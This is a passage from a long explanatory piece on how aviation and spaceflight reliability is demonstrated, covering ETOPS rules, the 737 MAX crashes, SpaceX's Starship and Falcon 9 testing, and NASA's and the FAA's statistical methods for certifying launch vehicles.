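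Flight hours are still useful as evidence about individual parts. If airlines have flown a type of pump for three million hours and it has failed 30 times, engineers have good evidence for a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours. They can then multiply such rates to estimate how likely several parts are to fail together, even if that combination has never occurred. The estimate depends on each part's record, whether the failures are independent, and whether the engineers thought of the combination. Where the FAA does not believe anyone can work out a probability, as with emergency evacuation equipment, it asks for particular design features or reliability tests instead.

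### How twins earned their routes

Regulators have let twin-engine airliners fly farther from an airport as the aircraft's record grew, which is the clearest case in aviation of a limit widening in this way. In 1953, when airliners had piston engines, US regulators restricted those with two or three engines to routes within 60 minutes' flying of a suitable airport, at the speed the aircraft could maintain with one engine stopped. They lifted the restriction for three-engine jets in 1964. Twins still had to detour near Greenland and Iceland to cross the North Atlantic, or leave those routes to aircraft with more engines.

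By the early 1980s jet engines had become much more reliable, and Boeing and Airbus had twin-engine airliners that could cross the ocean. In 1985 the FAA allowed the airline TWA to fly Boeing 767s up to 90 minutes from an airport, and then 120. The FAA published general conditions for 120 minutes the same year and added a 180-minute limit in 1988. To qualify for 180 minutes, an airline normally needed about a year's experience at 120 minutes with the same combination of aircraft and engine. These permissions became known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operational performance standards.

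The regulators looked mainly at how often engines shut down in flight for any reason, including when the crew shut one down as a precaution. Under the present US rules, makers track the world fleet's average shutdown rate over 12 months. For each permitted rate, the table shows our calculations of how many engine hours without a shutdown would demonstrate it at 95% confidence, and how often both engines would stop on one flight if their failures were independent.

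| Diversion time | Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Clean engine hours needed | Loss of both engines, per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 150,000 | 2.4 |
| Beyond 180 minutes (330 in this example) | 0.01 | 300,000 | 1.1 |

Once airlines have made the fixes required for ETOPS, fleets approved for 120 minutes must also get down to 0.02.

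The last column comes from a simple formula. If each engine shuts down at a rate r per hour, one of the two will stop about 2r times per flight hour. The other must then run for the diversion time T, and the chance that it stops too is about rT. Multiplying gives

rate of losing both engines ≈ 2r²T

Halving the shutdown rate therefore cuts the risk to a quarter, which offsets a diversion four times as long. The formula overstates the risk because it treats the aircraft as always being at the greatest permitted distance from an airport, when it spends most of a flight closer.

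This made it practical to extend the limit based on service experience. Double engine failures were too rare to wait for, but single shutdowns were common enough to count, and airlines were already flying the same engines on shorter routes. For approval based on service history, the FAA normally looks for at least 250,000 engine hours across the world fleet. At the shutdown rate permitted for 180-minute approval, that many hours would produce about five shutdowns, enough to show roughly whether an engine was reliable enough. The aircraft also had type certificates before they began to build this record.

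Again, engines did not always fail independently. In 1983 all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar lost their oil near Miami because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. The crew restarted one and landed. ETOPS rules therefore discourage airlines from letting one mechanic do the same job on both engines during a single maintenance visit. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a fuel leak. The crew glided to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived.

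Longer diversions also place demands on the rest of the aircraft. The fire suppression in the cargo hold has to last until landing, the electrical system has to keep working without one engine's generator, and the aircraft has to carry enough fuel to reach the diversion airport at low altitude if the cabin loses pressure. Before departure, the airline checks the weather forecast at the airports the crew might need.

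Boeing did not want to wait for the 777 to build a service record, because United Airlines, the aircraft's first customer, wanted 180-minute approval from the start. In 1994 the FAA set special conditions that let design work and testing substitute for that record. Boeing and the engine makers studied what had caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft and had to show how the new design prevented them. Engineers ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground. Boeing also flew an aircraft through 1,000 flight cycles, made eight diversions of 180 minutes on one engine, and tracked every problem until there was a fix. The FAA granted the approval on 30 May 1995, about a week before the 777 entered service.

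The test flights alone could not have demonstrated the required shutdown rate. If each of the 1,000 flights had lasted two hours, with no shutdowns, they would have provided 4,000 engine hours and an upper bound of 0.75 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, nearly 40 times the permitted rate. The case depended on the analysis of earlier shutdowns and on the assumption that the new engines would not fail in new ways. That assumption did not entirely hold for every version. In 1997 British Airways temporarily took its General Electric-powered 777s off transatlantic routes because gearbox bearings were wearing.

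Regulators have since allowed diversion times well beyond 180 minutes. The FAA allowed 207 minutes on some North Pacific routes in 2000, and a new rule in 2007 made longer diversions possible. The FAA approved versions of the 777 for 330 minutes in 2011. European regulators approved the A350-900 for up to 370 minutes in 2014, before it had carried paying passengers.

Regulators can also shorten the limit. In 2018 the FAA cut the diversion time for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140. A long run at high thrust could make compressor blades in these engines vibrate at a frequency that could crack them. If one engine failed, the pilot would have to run the other at high thrust for a long time, which would make it more likely to fail too. The formula 2r²T is based on the assumption that one failure doesn't make the other more likely.

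### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one angle-of-attack sensor led a flight-control function to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Boeing had added the function, called MCAS, because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles of attack. The original version was for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It operated only when the angle of attack and the load were both high, and it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6° at a time. Test flights in 2016 showed that handling near a low-speed stall also needed correction, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5°. Because a low-speed stall would not meet the load condition, Boeing dropped that condition, which meant a single sensor could activate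 MCAS.

The enlarged function could move the nose much further, but Boeing still classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic, so neither the one-in-a-billion target nor the ban on single failures applied. The classification relied on pilots quickly recognising and countering the problem. Boeing had checked their reactions in a simulator by moving the tail, but the NTSB found in 2019 that these tests had left out the other alarms a failed sensor would trigger. On the accident flights, the pilots also had to deal with a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. US guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but a congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

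Pilots had little chance to prepare, because Boeing left MCAS out of their manuals. The FAA had agreed to this, but the officials who decided on pilot training did not know that MCAS now worked at low speeds. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

More ordinary test flights would probably not have revealed the danger. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by the second crash, or about 250,000 per accident. At that rate, 300 hours of flying, perhaps 150 flights, had about a 0.06% chance of including an accident. A simulator session that reproduced the failed sensor and all its alarms could have exposed the mistake in an afternoon. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency relied on an instruction to pilots and let the fleet keep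 flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and shuts off if they disagree by too much. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and never with more force than the pilots can overcome with the control column. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

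Congress changed the certification process that December. Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, and the new law restricted this delegation for critical design features. It also required makers to disclose more about such features and the FAA to review assumptions about how pilots respond. In its 2024 guidance on system safety, the FAA followed one of the law's instructions by emphasising that makers should clearly document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them.

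The law also required a modern crew-alerting system on aircraft certified after 2022. Congress later exempted the two MAX models not yet certified, on condition that Boeing add another check on angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings. Boeing (2026) announced that the FAA had certified the smaller model, the 737-7, in the third quarter of 2026 and the larger 737-10 in October. The 737-7 had first flown more than eight years earlier.

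## The rocket developer's case: flying early and redesigning after losses

Test pilots at Boeing and Airbus expect to land their aircraft safely, but SpaceX, the American company that builds the Falcon 9 and Starship rockets, has launched many prototypes that its engineers thought might explode. The engineers argue that flying an imperfect vehicle exposes faults sooner and more cheaply than further analysis would.

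In December 2020 SpaceX prepared to fly SN8, a prototype of Starship's upper stage, to about 12 kilometres and land it upright. Elon Musk, the company's founder, put the chance of complete success at about one in three. SpaceX said in a statement carried by collectSPACE that "success is not measured by completion of specific objectives" but by how much the engineers could learn. SN8 came down on target but too fast, and exploded. Musk said afterwards that "we got all the data we needed", The Space Review reported.

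Hardly any flight can fail by that standard, because even an explosion produces data. A better argument for flying early is that it soon reveals the most common faults, including some that engineers would not have thought to simulate. A fault that occurs on half of all flights has a 97% chance of appearing within the first five, but a fault that occurs on one flight in 100 has only a 5% chance.

Waiting also costs money. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, the company spent about $3 billion on research and development for Starship in 2025, or about $8 million a day. If a prototype costs $100 million to build, losing it costs as much as about 12 days of the programme's spending, so a flight that saves a month of analysis saves money even if it destroys the prototype.

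### Why rockets suit the method

An aircraft crew can hold 310 knots for as long as they need to measure the damping, then return and land. A climbing rocket cannot hold a speed. It accelerates as it burns propellant and gets lighter, passing through each combination of speed and air density once, within seconds. If the engines stop, it falls, and for most of the climb it is far too heavy to land.

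Slower flights also reveal little about reentry. At a given air density, the rate at which air heats a returning spacecraft's nose rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a ship falling back at half of orbital speed would be heated at about an eighth of the rate.

Ground tests can also miss problems that appear in flight. In January 2025 a Starship upper stage caught fire and broke up after a vibration in its fuel system caused leaks. Space Insider's *SpaceX Engineers Offer Lessons Learned* reports that the vibration was much stronger than any engineers had seen on the ground. Once engineers knew from the flight what to look for, SpaceX fired the next ship's engines on a stand for 60 seconds, at several thrust levels and with three arrangements of the fuel lines, to recreate the vibration. SatNews (2025) reported that the results led to changes in the fuel lines, the propellant temperature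 and the thrust.

A lost prototype also matters less when nobody is on board. Most rockets have always dropped their boosters into the sea, so their makers already expect to lose the hardware. A launch licence requires SpaceX to protect people outside the rocket, not the rocket.

### Hops before high flights

SpaceX tests engines and simpler vehicles before it flies a whole rocket. In the year before SN8 flew, the company started its new Raptor engine 330 times on the ground and ran it for more than 16,000 seconds. It had also flown a squat test vehicle, at first tied to the ground, and two prototypes to about 150 metres.

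Five prototypes then flew to around 10 kilometres, where they shut down their engines, fell horizontally and tried to turn upright for landing. SN8 crashed because pressure fell in the small tank that feeds the engines during landing, and SpaceX responded by pressurising that tank with helium. SN9 crashed in February 2021 when one of its two landing engines failed to restart, so SN10 lit three engines and shut down those it did not need. SN10 landed hard in March and blew up several minutes later. Musk said an engine had probably taken in some of the helium, so the fix made after SN8's crash probably caused SN10's failure.

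SN11 broke up later that month, shortly after its landing burn began. SN15 landed intact in May. Four vehicles had exploded in five months of tests, but SpaceX had found and corrected several faults in a manoeuvre that nobody had tried with so large a vehicle.

### Landing the Falcon 9

Customers paid for most of the Falcon 9 landing experiments. The booster fires for the first two or three minutes of flight, then separates while the upper stage carries the satellite to orbit. SpaceX could therefore try to land boosters after they had done the work the customer paid for. A failed landing destroyed hardware that other companies would have thrown away. The legs, steering fins and reserve propellant did, however, reduce the weight the rocket could carry.

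The company had tried parachutes in 2010, but the boosters broke up before these could open. It then practised landing under engine power with test vehicles at low altitude, and in 2013 began trying it after real launches:

- In September 2013 a booster restarted its engines on the way down, but it began to roll. The spin threw propellant against the tank walls, away from the outlet, and the last engine stopped too soon.
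- In April and July 2014 boosters slowed almost to a hover over the ocean, then toppled into the water and broke up.
- In January 2015 a booster reached a floating platform, but its steering fins had run out of hydraulic fluid. It hit the deck at an angle and exploded. SpaceX increased the supply of fluid.
- In April 2015 a booster touched down on the platform and tipped over, because a throttle valve had responded too slowly.
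- On 21 December 2015 a booster landed upright at Cape Canaveral after launching 11 communications satellites.

In June 2015, between the last two of these, a Falcon 9 carrying cargo for the International Space Station broke up on its way to orbit. SpaceX concluded that a strut holding a helium bottle in the upper stage had snapped at about a fifth of its rated load. Neither the landing attempts nor the rocket's 18 earlier flights had revealed a problem with the strut. The company stopped using that type of strut and began testing each replacement.

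Several boosters crashed in 2016 as well, but by 2017 SpaceX was recovering and reusing them routinely. By the end of March 2026 the Falcon 9 had made about 620 orbital launches, more than 99% of them successful, and SpaceX had reflown one booster 34 times. The last major version of the rocket, introduced in 2018, made more than 500 of these launches. Most of the record therefore comes from a fairly settled design, flown after the period of frequent crashes and redesigns.

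### Starship's first 15 flights

Starship is a harder project. SpaceX wants to recover both the Super Heavy booster and the upper stage, called the "ship", by catching them with mechanical arms on the launch tower. The two stages together stand 124 metres tall, and the booster has 33 engines. The table lists each flight's main new objective and what SpaceX changed next in the design or plan.

| Flight | New objective | Result | Change for the next flight |
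|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2023 | Clear the pad with both stages | Engines failed; rocket spun and broke up; launch pad badly damaged | Water system under the rocket; new way of separating the stages |
| 2, November 2023 | Separate with the ship's engines already firing | Stages separated, then both exploded | Better filters in the booster; fire protection in the ship |
| 3, March 2024 | Reach almost orbital speed and reenter | Reached the speed; ship rolled and broke up on reentry; booster broke up just above the sea | More roll thrusters on the ship; more filters in the booster |
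| 4, June 2024 | Bring both stages down gently in the sea | Succeeded, though heat burned through part of a flap | New heat-shield tiles with a backup layer |
| 5, October 2024 | Catch the booster | Tower caught it; ship came down in the sea | Stronger booster structure |
| 6, November 2024 | Restart a ship engine in space | Succeeded; damage to the tower forced the booster out to sea | Second version of the ship, with smaller flaps and new fuel lines |
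| 7, January 2025 | Release dummy satellites | Ship leaked, burned and broke up; tower caught the booster | Altered fuel lines; more vents; nitrogen to suppress fires |
| 8, March 2025 | Same as Flight 7 | Ship engine failed and the ship tumbled; tower caught the booster | Tighter engine joints; better propellant drains |
| 9, May 2025 | Refly a booster | Booster broke up during landing; ship leaked, lost control and broke up | Redesigned part in the fuel tank's pressure system; gentler booster descent |
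| 10, August 2025 | Still to release dummy satellites | Succeeded; both stages came down in the sea | Seals between heat-shield tiles |
| 11, October 2025 | Try a new sequence of booster landing engines | Succeeded; both stages came down in the sea | Third version of the rocket, with new engines and a new pad |
| 12, May 2026 | Fly the third version | Ship came down in the sea; most booster engines failed to restart, and it hit the water hard | Six new booster engines after an aborted launch |
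| 13, July 2026 | Release a full set of real satellites | Ship stayed afloat after landing; booster again hit the water too fast | Aim for orbit |
| 14, September 2026 | Reach orbit | Ship lost an engine but released 26 satellites in orbit; both stages came down in the sea | Attempt to catch both stages |
| 15, November 2026 | Catch the ship | Tower caught it; booster came down in the sea | Repeat the mission |

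Several of these steps resemble envelope expansion. SpaceX brought the booster down beside an imaginary tower in the Gulf of Mexico before risking a real one, and landed the ship gently in the sea eight times before first trying to catch it. Until Flight 14 the ship stayed just short of orbital speed, so it would fall back into the ocean even if its engines never restarted. A ship stuck in orbit might have come down anywhere along its path.

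SpaceX has also deliberately tested Starship's safety margin by leaving tiles off the heat shield on some flights to see how much damage the ship could survive. This is the closest Starship has come to the aircraft test in which a wing is loaded until it breaks. Musk said the bare patches explained some of the white colouring on the ship that came back from Flight 10, The Space Review reported.

An aircraft team clears the next speed because its readings agree with a prediction, but SpaceX has often moved on while a fault remained. Before the July flight, engines failed to ignite on the pad and the company replaced six, according to Fortune (2026). All 33 engines then fired at liftoff, but too few restarted for the landing. Two months later SpaceX attempted orbit anyway. This was a reasonable choice for an uncrewed test over the sea, because the ship can still test something else if the booster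 crashes on its way back.

Flight 14 launched on 28 September. SpaceX had planned a flight of about 10 hours (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX's next Starship launch will lift off on Sept. 22*). After one of the ship's engines shut down early during the climb, controllers went ahead with the satellite deployment but brought the ship down after about three hours. Flight 15 launched on 13 November. SpaceX called off the booster catch over safety concerns (Cosmic Log, 2026, *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch*). The next day, 22.5 hours after launch, the tower caught the ship for the first time (Aviation Week, 2026, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*). SpaceX has since test-fired the ship for Flight 16, which will launch on 16 December at the earliest (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*).

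### Faults in new versions

The worst run of losses came after a redesign. The first version of the ship reached the sea under control on Flights 4, 5 and 6, but the next three ships, all of the second version, broke up. SpaceX had promised that the second version would bring "major improvements to reliability and performance", in a notice carried by Ex Terra's *Seventh Starship Test Flight Slated for Thursday Afternoon*.

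People disagree about whether these losses had a common cause. Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its 'Exploding Starships' Problem?* argued that all three were essentially the same mishap, with leaks, fires and explosions in the fuel system. NASASpaceflight (2025) suspected the second version's new fuel lines, which might have been long and thin enough to vibrate dangerously once the oxygen tank was nearly empty. Some experts thought damping the vibration would require adding mass to the ship, which would have reduced its payload.

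Australian Aviation's *Raptor engine failure caused Starship explosion* reported that SpaceX blamed the loss of Flight 8 on a hardware failure in one engine, and said the cause was different from that of Flight 7. SpaceX concluded this after more than 100 long engine firings on the ground. It traced the leak on Flight 9 to a part that helps to pressurise the fuel tank. Flights 10 and 11 then succeeded with the same basic design. This supports SpaceX's account only modestly, because a ship that failed half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of completing two flights in a row.

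Whatever the cause, the losses show a weakness in learning from flights. A flight tests the ship's systems in order, so a fault that destroys the ship after eight minutes prevents engineers from testing anything planned for later. SpaceX meant to release dummy satellites and test changes to the heat shield on Flight 7, but it did not manage both until seven months later, after losing three more ships, one of them in a ground test. Engineers working on the ground can study the engines, the satellite door and the heat shield at the same time.

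With Starship's third version, the problems shifted to the booster. The launch tower had caught earlier boosters three times, but the first two third-version boosters hit the sea at high speed, and SpaceX had not caught one by the end of Flight 15. George Sowers, a former chief scientist at the rival launch company United Launch Alliance, told Scientific American that Starship's recurring engine problems worried him. But the ship has completed all four flights of this version, twice after losing an engine during the climb. Its spare engine capacity lets it survive some faults that SpaceX has not yet fixed.

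### The bill

SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship, against about $400 million to develop the Falcon 9, according to Reuters' *SpaceX spending on Starship tops $15bn in rush for airline-like rocketry* (2026). Starship would be expected to cost more because it is much larger and has a reusable upper stage, but the comparison still shows that losing prototypes can be expensive. Customers had paid for the Falcon 9 boosters that crashed. The early Starship flights had no paying customers, though NASA has paid SpaceX at least $3 billion towards using the rocket to land astronauts on the Moon.

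Building the factory early also adds work to each redesign. SpaceX built a production site in Texas while the design was still changing, so that it could replace lost vehicles quickly. Hans Koenigsmann, a former SpaceX vice president for flight reliability, told Reuters that each change to the rocket now also means a change to the factory.

Losing a vehicle also delays the next flight. SpaceX took 82 days to fly again after Flight 8 and 91 days after Flight 9, a gap in which another ship exploded on a test stand. The gap between the successful Flights 5 and 6 was 37 days. At $8 million a day, the extra 45 days after Flight 8 come to about $360 million, on top of the price of the lost vehicle. SpaceX had hoped for as many as 25 launches in 2025 but made five.

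### New Glenn and the Space Launch System

Two other large rockets reached orbit on their first flights. NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) first went through years of analysis and ground testing. Engineers loaded a full-size copy of its hydrogen tank until it buckled, at more than 2.6 times the load they expected in flight. They also fired the engines of the core stage that would later fly, while it was held on a stand. The first firing, in January 2021, stopped after about a minute, and the second ran for the full eight minutes. In November 2022 the rocket sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon. Its second flight, in April 2026, carried four astronauts.

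NASA could put people on the second SLS flight because its evidence, like that for an airliner, came from calculations that engineers had checked against tests of the parts, not from counting flights. But Congress had wanted the rocket by the end of 2016, and it flew almost six years late. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each rocket would cost about $2.2 billion to build.

At that price, NASA could not have treated the first few rockets as experiments. It also could not easily switch to SpaceX's method, because each new rocket takes years to build. SpaceX can fly early because it has more vehicles waiting, some of which its engineers already consider outdated. The two organisations' methods differ partly because SpaceX can spare more rockets.

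Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, is an intermediate case. Its New Glenn rocket reached orbit on its first launch in January 2025, but the booster's engines failed to restart properly and it was destroyed on the way down. The company changed how it managed the propellant and cooled the engines before ignition, and in November 2025 the second booster landed on a ship at sea. SpaceX needed far more launches to land its first Falcon 9, but Blue Origin had SpaceX's example to learn from and had been landing a smaller rocket, New Shepard, since 2015.

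Blue Origin and SpaceX presented their plans for New Glenn and Starship in September 2016. New Glenn placed a payload in orbit 20 months before Starship did, and Blue Origin lost no full-size rockets in flight before that. The programmes were closer than that gap suggests. By March 2024, ten months before New Glenn first flew, Starship had come within a small engine burn of orbit, and SpaceX chose to use the following flights to test reentry and landing. SpaceX was also trying to recover its second stage, which Blue Origin discards. Nobody has built the same rocket by both methods, so these dates can't show which is faster.

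SpaceX's method has worked fastest on problems that engineers could isolate and retest within weeks. The company landed an upper-stage prototype after five months of high-altitude flights, and brought both stages down gently in the sea on the fourth flight of the whole rocket. The method has worked less well when the company changed many parts at once, because each new version of Starship brought new faults.

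### Counting the successes

Starship's success rate depends on what counts as success, and a satellite owner, an astronaut and a company hoping to reuse the booster would each need a different measure. By one common count, 10 of the 15 launches succeeded, because the ship reached its planned path and went on to its main tasks. The ship came down under control on nine flights, and both stages did so on seven. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Nails Test Objectives For Starship-Super Heavy Flight 13* (2026) described the flight as a successful test, although the booster slammed into the sea. That description is fair, because SpaceX was also testing the ship.

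None of these totals gives the failure rate of the current rocket, because most of the failures and more than half of the successes came from versions that SpaceX no longer flies. The third version of the ship has flown four times and come down under control each time. By the zero-failure equation, its failure rate could still be as high as 53%, even if SpaceX had changed nothing between flights.

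The Falcon 9's record is far stronger, but it would not be good enough for an airliner. If airliners succeeded on 99.5% of flights, an airport with 1,000 departures a day would have five failures daily. SpaceX showed with the Falcon 9 that a company can crash boosters while it learns and still end up with a dependable launcher, but it demonstrated that dependability later, over hundreds of flights in which the design changed much less.

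## How many successful flights a rocket needs before customers trust it

Customers had to decide whether to trust the Falcon 9 long before it had made the hundreds of launches that earned its reputation. A launch licence doesn't guarantee that a rocket will work, so a satellite's owner, or an agency sending astronauts, has to judge how likely the rocket is to reach orbit.

### NASA's flight counts

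NASA matches rockets to payloads by how much risk it will accept. NASA (2008) set out the rules in policy directive NPD 8610.7D, which it still cited in 2023. Payloads range from Class A, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, to Class D, such as the small TROPICS satellites that observe storms. ESCAPADE, a pair of small Mars probes also in Class D, launched on New Glenn's second flight in November 2025.

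A company can usually choose between a longer flight record and a closer inspection:

| Rocket category | Payloads | Flights needed with least review | With more review | With most review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Class D | None | – | – |
| 2 (medium risk) | Classes C and D, sometimes B | 6 successes in a row | 3 successes, at least 2 in a row | 1 success |
| 3 (low risk) | All classes | 14 successes in a row | 6 successes, at least 3 in a row | 3 successes, at least 2 in a row |

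After 14 straight successes, NASA does fairly little extra checking. It assesses the design's reliability, confirms that the rocket performed as predicted in flight, and makes sure the company has resolved any anomalies. After only six, NASA also reviews the whole design, audits the factory, and independently checks the company's calculations. After only three, its engineers examine the rocket subsystem by subsystem and trace how the complete vehicle could fail.

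The shorter routes matter because new rockets fly rarely. The research firm Quilty Space estimates that new providers average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years (cited in Novelly, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*). At that pace, 14 flights would take about five years even if none failed. In the directive's previous version, NASA reserved the six-flight and three-flight routes into Category 3 for rockets evolved from a family it had already certified. It has since dropped that condition, so a newcomer can use those routes too.

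### What 14 successes show

NASA says that 14 straight successes represent 95% demonstrated reliability, and six represent 89%. Demonstrated reliability is the success rate that a record of flights supports at a stated confidence, and here the confidence is only 50%. A rocket that succeeds 95% of the time has about an even chance of completing 14 flights without a failure, and so does an 89% rocket over six flights:

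0.95^14 ≈ 0.49

0.89^6 ≈ 0.50

At the usual 95% confidence, the zero-failure equation gives much lower figures. The table assumes a record with no failures.

| Straight successes | Reliability at 50% confidence | Reliability at 95% confidence | Who uses this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | NASA, Category 2 with most review |
| 2 | 71% | 22% | US military, shortest low-risk route |
| 3 | 79% | 37% | NASA, Category 3 with most review |
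| 6 | 89% | 61% | NASA, Category 2 with least review |
| 7 | 91% | 65% | NASA, Falcon 9 before it carried astronauts |
| 14 | 95% | 81% | NASA, Category 3 with least review |
| 59 | 99% | 95% | None of these customers |

A rocket that fails one time in ten would have a 23% chance of passing the 14-flight test. If NASA required 95% reliability at 95% confidence, a company would need 59 straight successes, or about 20 years of launches at three a year.

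NASA acknowledges the 50% figure in the directive but argues that its real confidence is "appreciably higher", because the calculation uses only the number of successes and not what its engineers learn from flight data and reviews. This argument is reasonable, but NASA does not say how much higher its confidence is. Like the assessors at Sizewell B, it has to use judgement to combine a test record with engineering evidence.

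After a failure, a rocket keeps its certification if a NASA engineering board agrees with the company about the cause and the correction. The failure also does not automatically break a run of successes if the part that failed already had a long enough flight history.

The Falcon 9 reached Category 2 in 2015. NASA then used it to launch TESS, a telescope that searches for planets around other stars, which NASA places in Class C. The rocket reached Category 3 in November 2018. By then it had made more than 60 launches, with one failure in flight and one explosion on the pad before a ground test, according to *SpaceX's Falcon 9 Rocket Certified to Launch NASA's Most Precious Science Missions* (Wall, 2018).

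### Why the first flights are riskier

A company can calculate a new rocket's reliability from the reliability of its parts, much as aircraft makers do for hydraulic systems. These calculations have been far too optimistic for early flights. They usually apply to a mature rocket, whose engineers have already found the design errors, installation mistakes and poor workmanship that show up when the whole vehicle flies.

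In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) examined the first two flights of new rockets from developers that already had at least five successful launches. Of 151 such flights since 1980, 15 failed, or about one in ten. Six of the failures occurred when the rocket separated its stages or shed the fairing, the shell that protects the payload.

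To estimate the risk for a particular design, Cross and Vesely worked out a failure rate for each kind of component. For example, three of the 148 upper-stage engines flown had failed, or about 2%, so a rocket with two of them has about a 4% chance of one failing. They did the same for the other components of an imaginary rocket with three main engines and two solid boosters. Multiplying the chances that each group of components works gives an 86.6% chance of success on the first flight, and so a 13.4% chance of failure.

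The estimated risk falls if the developer uses proven components. Cross and Vesely's estimate fell to about 9% when they gave their imaginary rocket credit for boosters, upper-stage engines and some steering equipment that had flown on other vehicles. How much credit to give is a matter of opinion, and they warn that new technology may fail in ways not found in the record.

Cross and Vesely also estimated that, if the rocket flew without a failure, the risk would fall from 13.4% to 7% after one success and 1.3% after ten. The initial drop may be too steep. They had pooled first and second flights because both seemed to fail about equally often, even though most second flights follow a successful first one. Their numbers fit a formula that gives the historical record about as much weight as one flight of the new rocket, so a single success nearly halves the estimate.

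The FAA also needs a failure probability, to work out the danger a launch poses to the public. It multiplies the chance that the rocket fails by the harm a failure would do. In 2000 it proposed that companies assume a 31% chance of failure on each of a rocket's first 15 flights and 10% on each of the next 15, and use the rocket's actual record only after those 30 flights.

The FAA replaced this plan with a more flexible method, and its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) called the old one "rigid". Under the old plan, a rocket with 14 successes and no failures would still have been assigned a 31% chance of failure, although a rocket that unreliable would have only about a 0.6% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row. The figure was also the same for every developer, regardless of experience. From 1980 to 2002, companies and agencies that had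 never launched successfully failed on 8 of 11 attempts with new rockets, while experienced ones failed on 5 of 18.

For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the 2005 method estimates the chance of failure from the record of similar developers, with an allowance for the small sample. Before any adjustment for the particular rocket, the estimate is about 40% for an experienced developer and 86% for a newcomer. After two flights, the estimate depends on the rocket's own record.

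| Successes so far, with no failures | FAA's 2000 proposal | FAA's 2005 method | Cross and Vesely's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 28% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 31% | 14% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 31% | 7% | 1.3% |

The last two columns differ by a factor of five or six, even though both describe a rocket that has never failed. For a rocket with no failures, the FAA takes a value halfway between zero and the highest failure rate consistent with the flights at 80% confidence. This errs on the high side, which is safer for the public. Cross and Vesely also started from a lower historical failure rate, partly because they counted substantially modified versions of existing rockets as new. Their list includes nine versions of the Atlas 5, and a variant of a proven rocket is less likely to fail than a new one.

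### Putting people on board

NASA's directive covers only payloads without a crew. The agency has set different conditions for astronauts in different programmes, and for the Space Shuttle it required no earlier launch. John Young and Robert Crippen flew the first Shuttle into orbit in April 1981. NASA had tested the engines on the ground and practised landings by releasing a prototype from a Boeing 747, but it had never launched the complete vehicle. The astronauts' ejection seats could have saved them only during parts of the flight.

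NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while many engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. Both groups were too optimistic about the early flights. Around the end of the programme in 2011, NASA analysts adjusted their risk model of the mature Shuttle to include the hazards that the agency had found and reduced since the early flights. They estimated that each early flight had carried roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster. By the last flights, the risk had fallen to about one in 90.

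The Shuttle nevertheless completed its first 24 flights without losing a crew. If the risk was one in ten per flight, the chance of this was about 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the later estimate is somewhat high. Those 24 successes could not have ruled the estimate out, because they show only that reliability was at least 88%, at 95% confidence. *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight, in January 1986, and all seven people aboard died.

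Those 24 flights were also less relevant to the 25th than their number suggests, because *Challenger* launched on a much colder morning than any before it. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several earlier launches, more often in cold weather. The FAA uses these seals to show why an analyst might need to adjust a rocket's failure estimate for conditions in which it has not proved reliable.

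NASA was more cautious with Crew Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that first carried astronauts in May 2020. It asked SpaceX to fly the Falcon 9 seven times in the fixed configuration that would carry the crew. SpaceX had been changing the rocket frequently, and after the pad explosion in 2016 it had redesigned the helium bottles inside the propellant tanks. The company could count launches that satellite customers had paid for towards the seven, just as it had used such launches for its landing experiments.

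Seven flights were still too few to show that the mission was safe enough. NASA wanted the chance of losing the crew to be no more than one in 270 over a whole mission, and by the 3/n formula, demonstrating that would have taken about 800 flawless missions. The agency based most of its safety case on analysis and also relied on the capsule's ability to escape a failing rocket. For example, if a rocket fails once in 50 flights and the escape system fails in one in ten emergencies, a rocket failure kills the crew only once in 500 flights.

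The rocket's record also provided no evidence about faults in the capsule. In April 2019 a Crew Dragon that had returned safely from an uncrewed trip to the International Space Station exploded on a test stand as SpaceX prepared to fire its escape engines. SpaceX changed the design, then tested the escape system during a launch in January 2020. The capsule separated from a Falcon 9 during the climb and came down safely under parachutes.

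### Vulcan's two certification flights

Military customers use a version of NASA's table. The U.S. Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, adopted it in 2011 in their *Coordinated Strategy for New Entrant Launch Vehicle Certification*. They added a route into the low-risk category that requires only two straight successes, but the government examines a rocket taking this route at every stage, from its requirements to the finished hardware.

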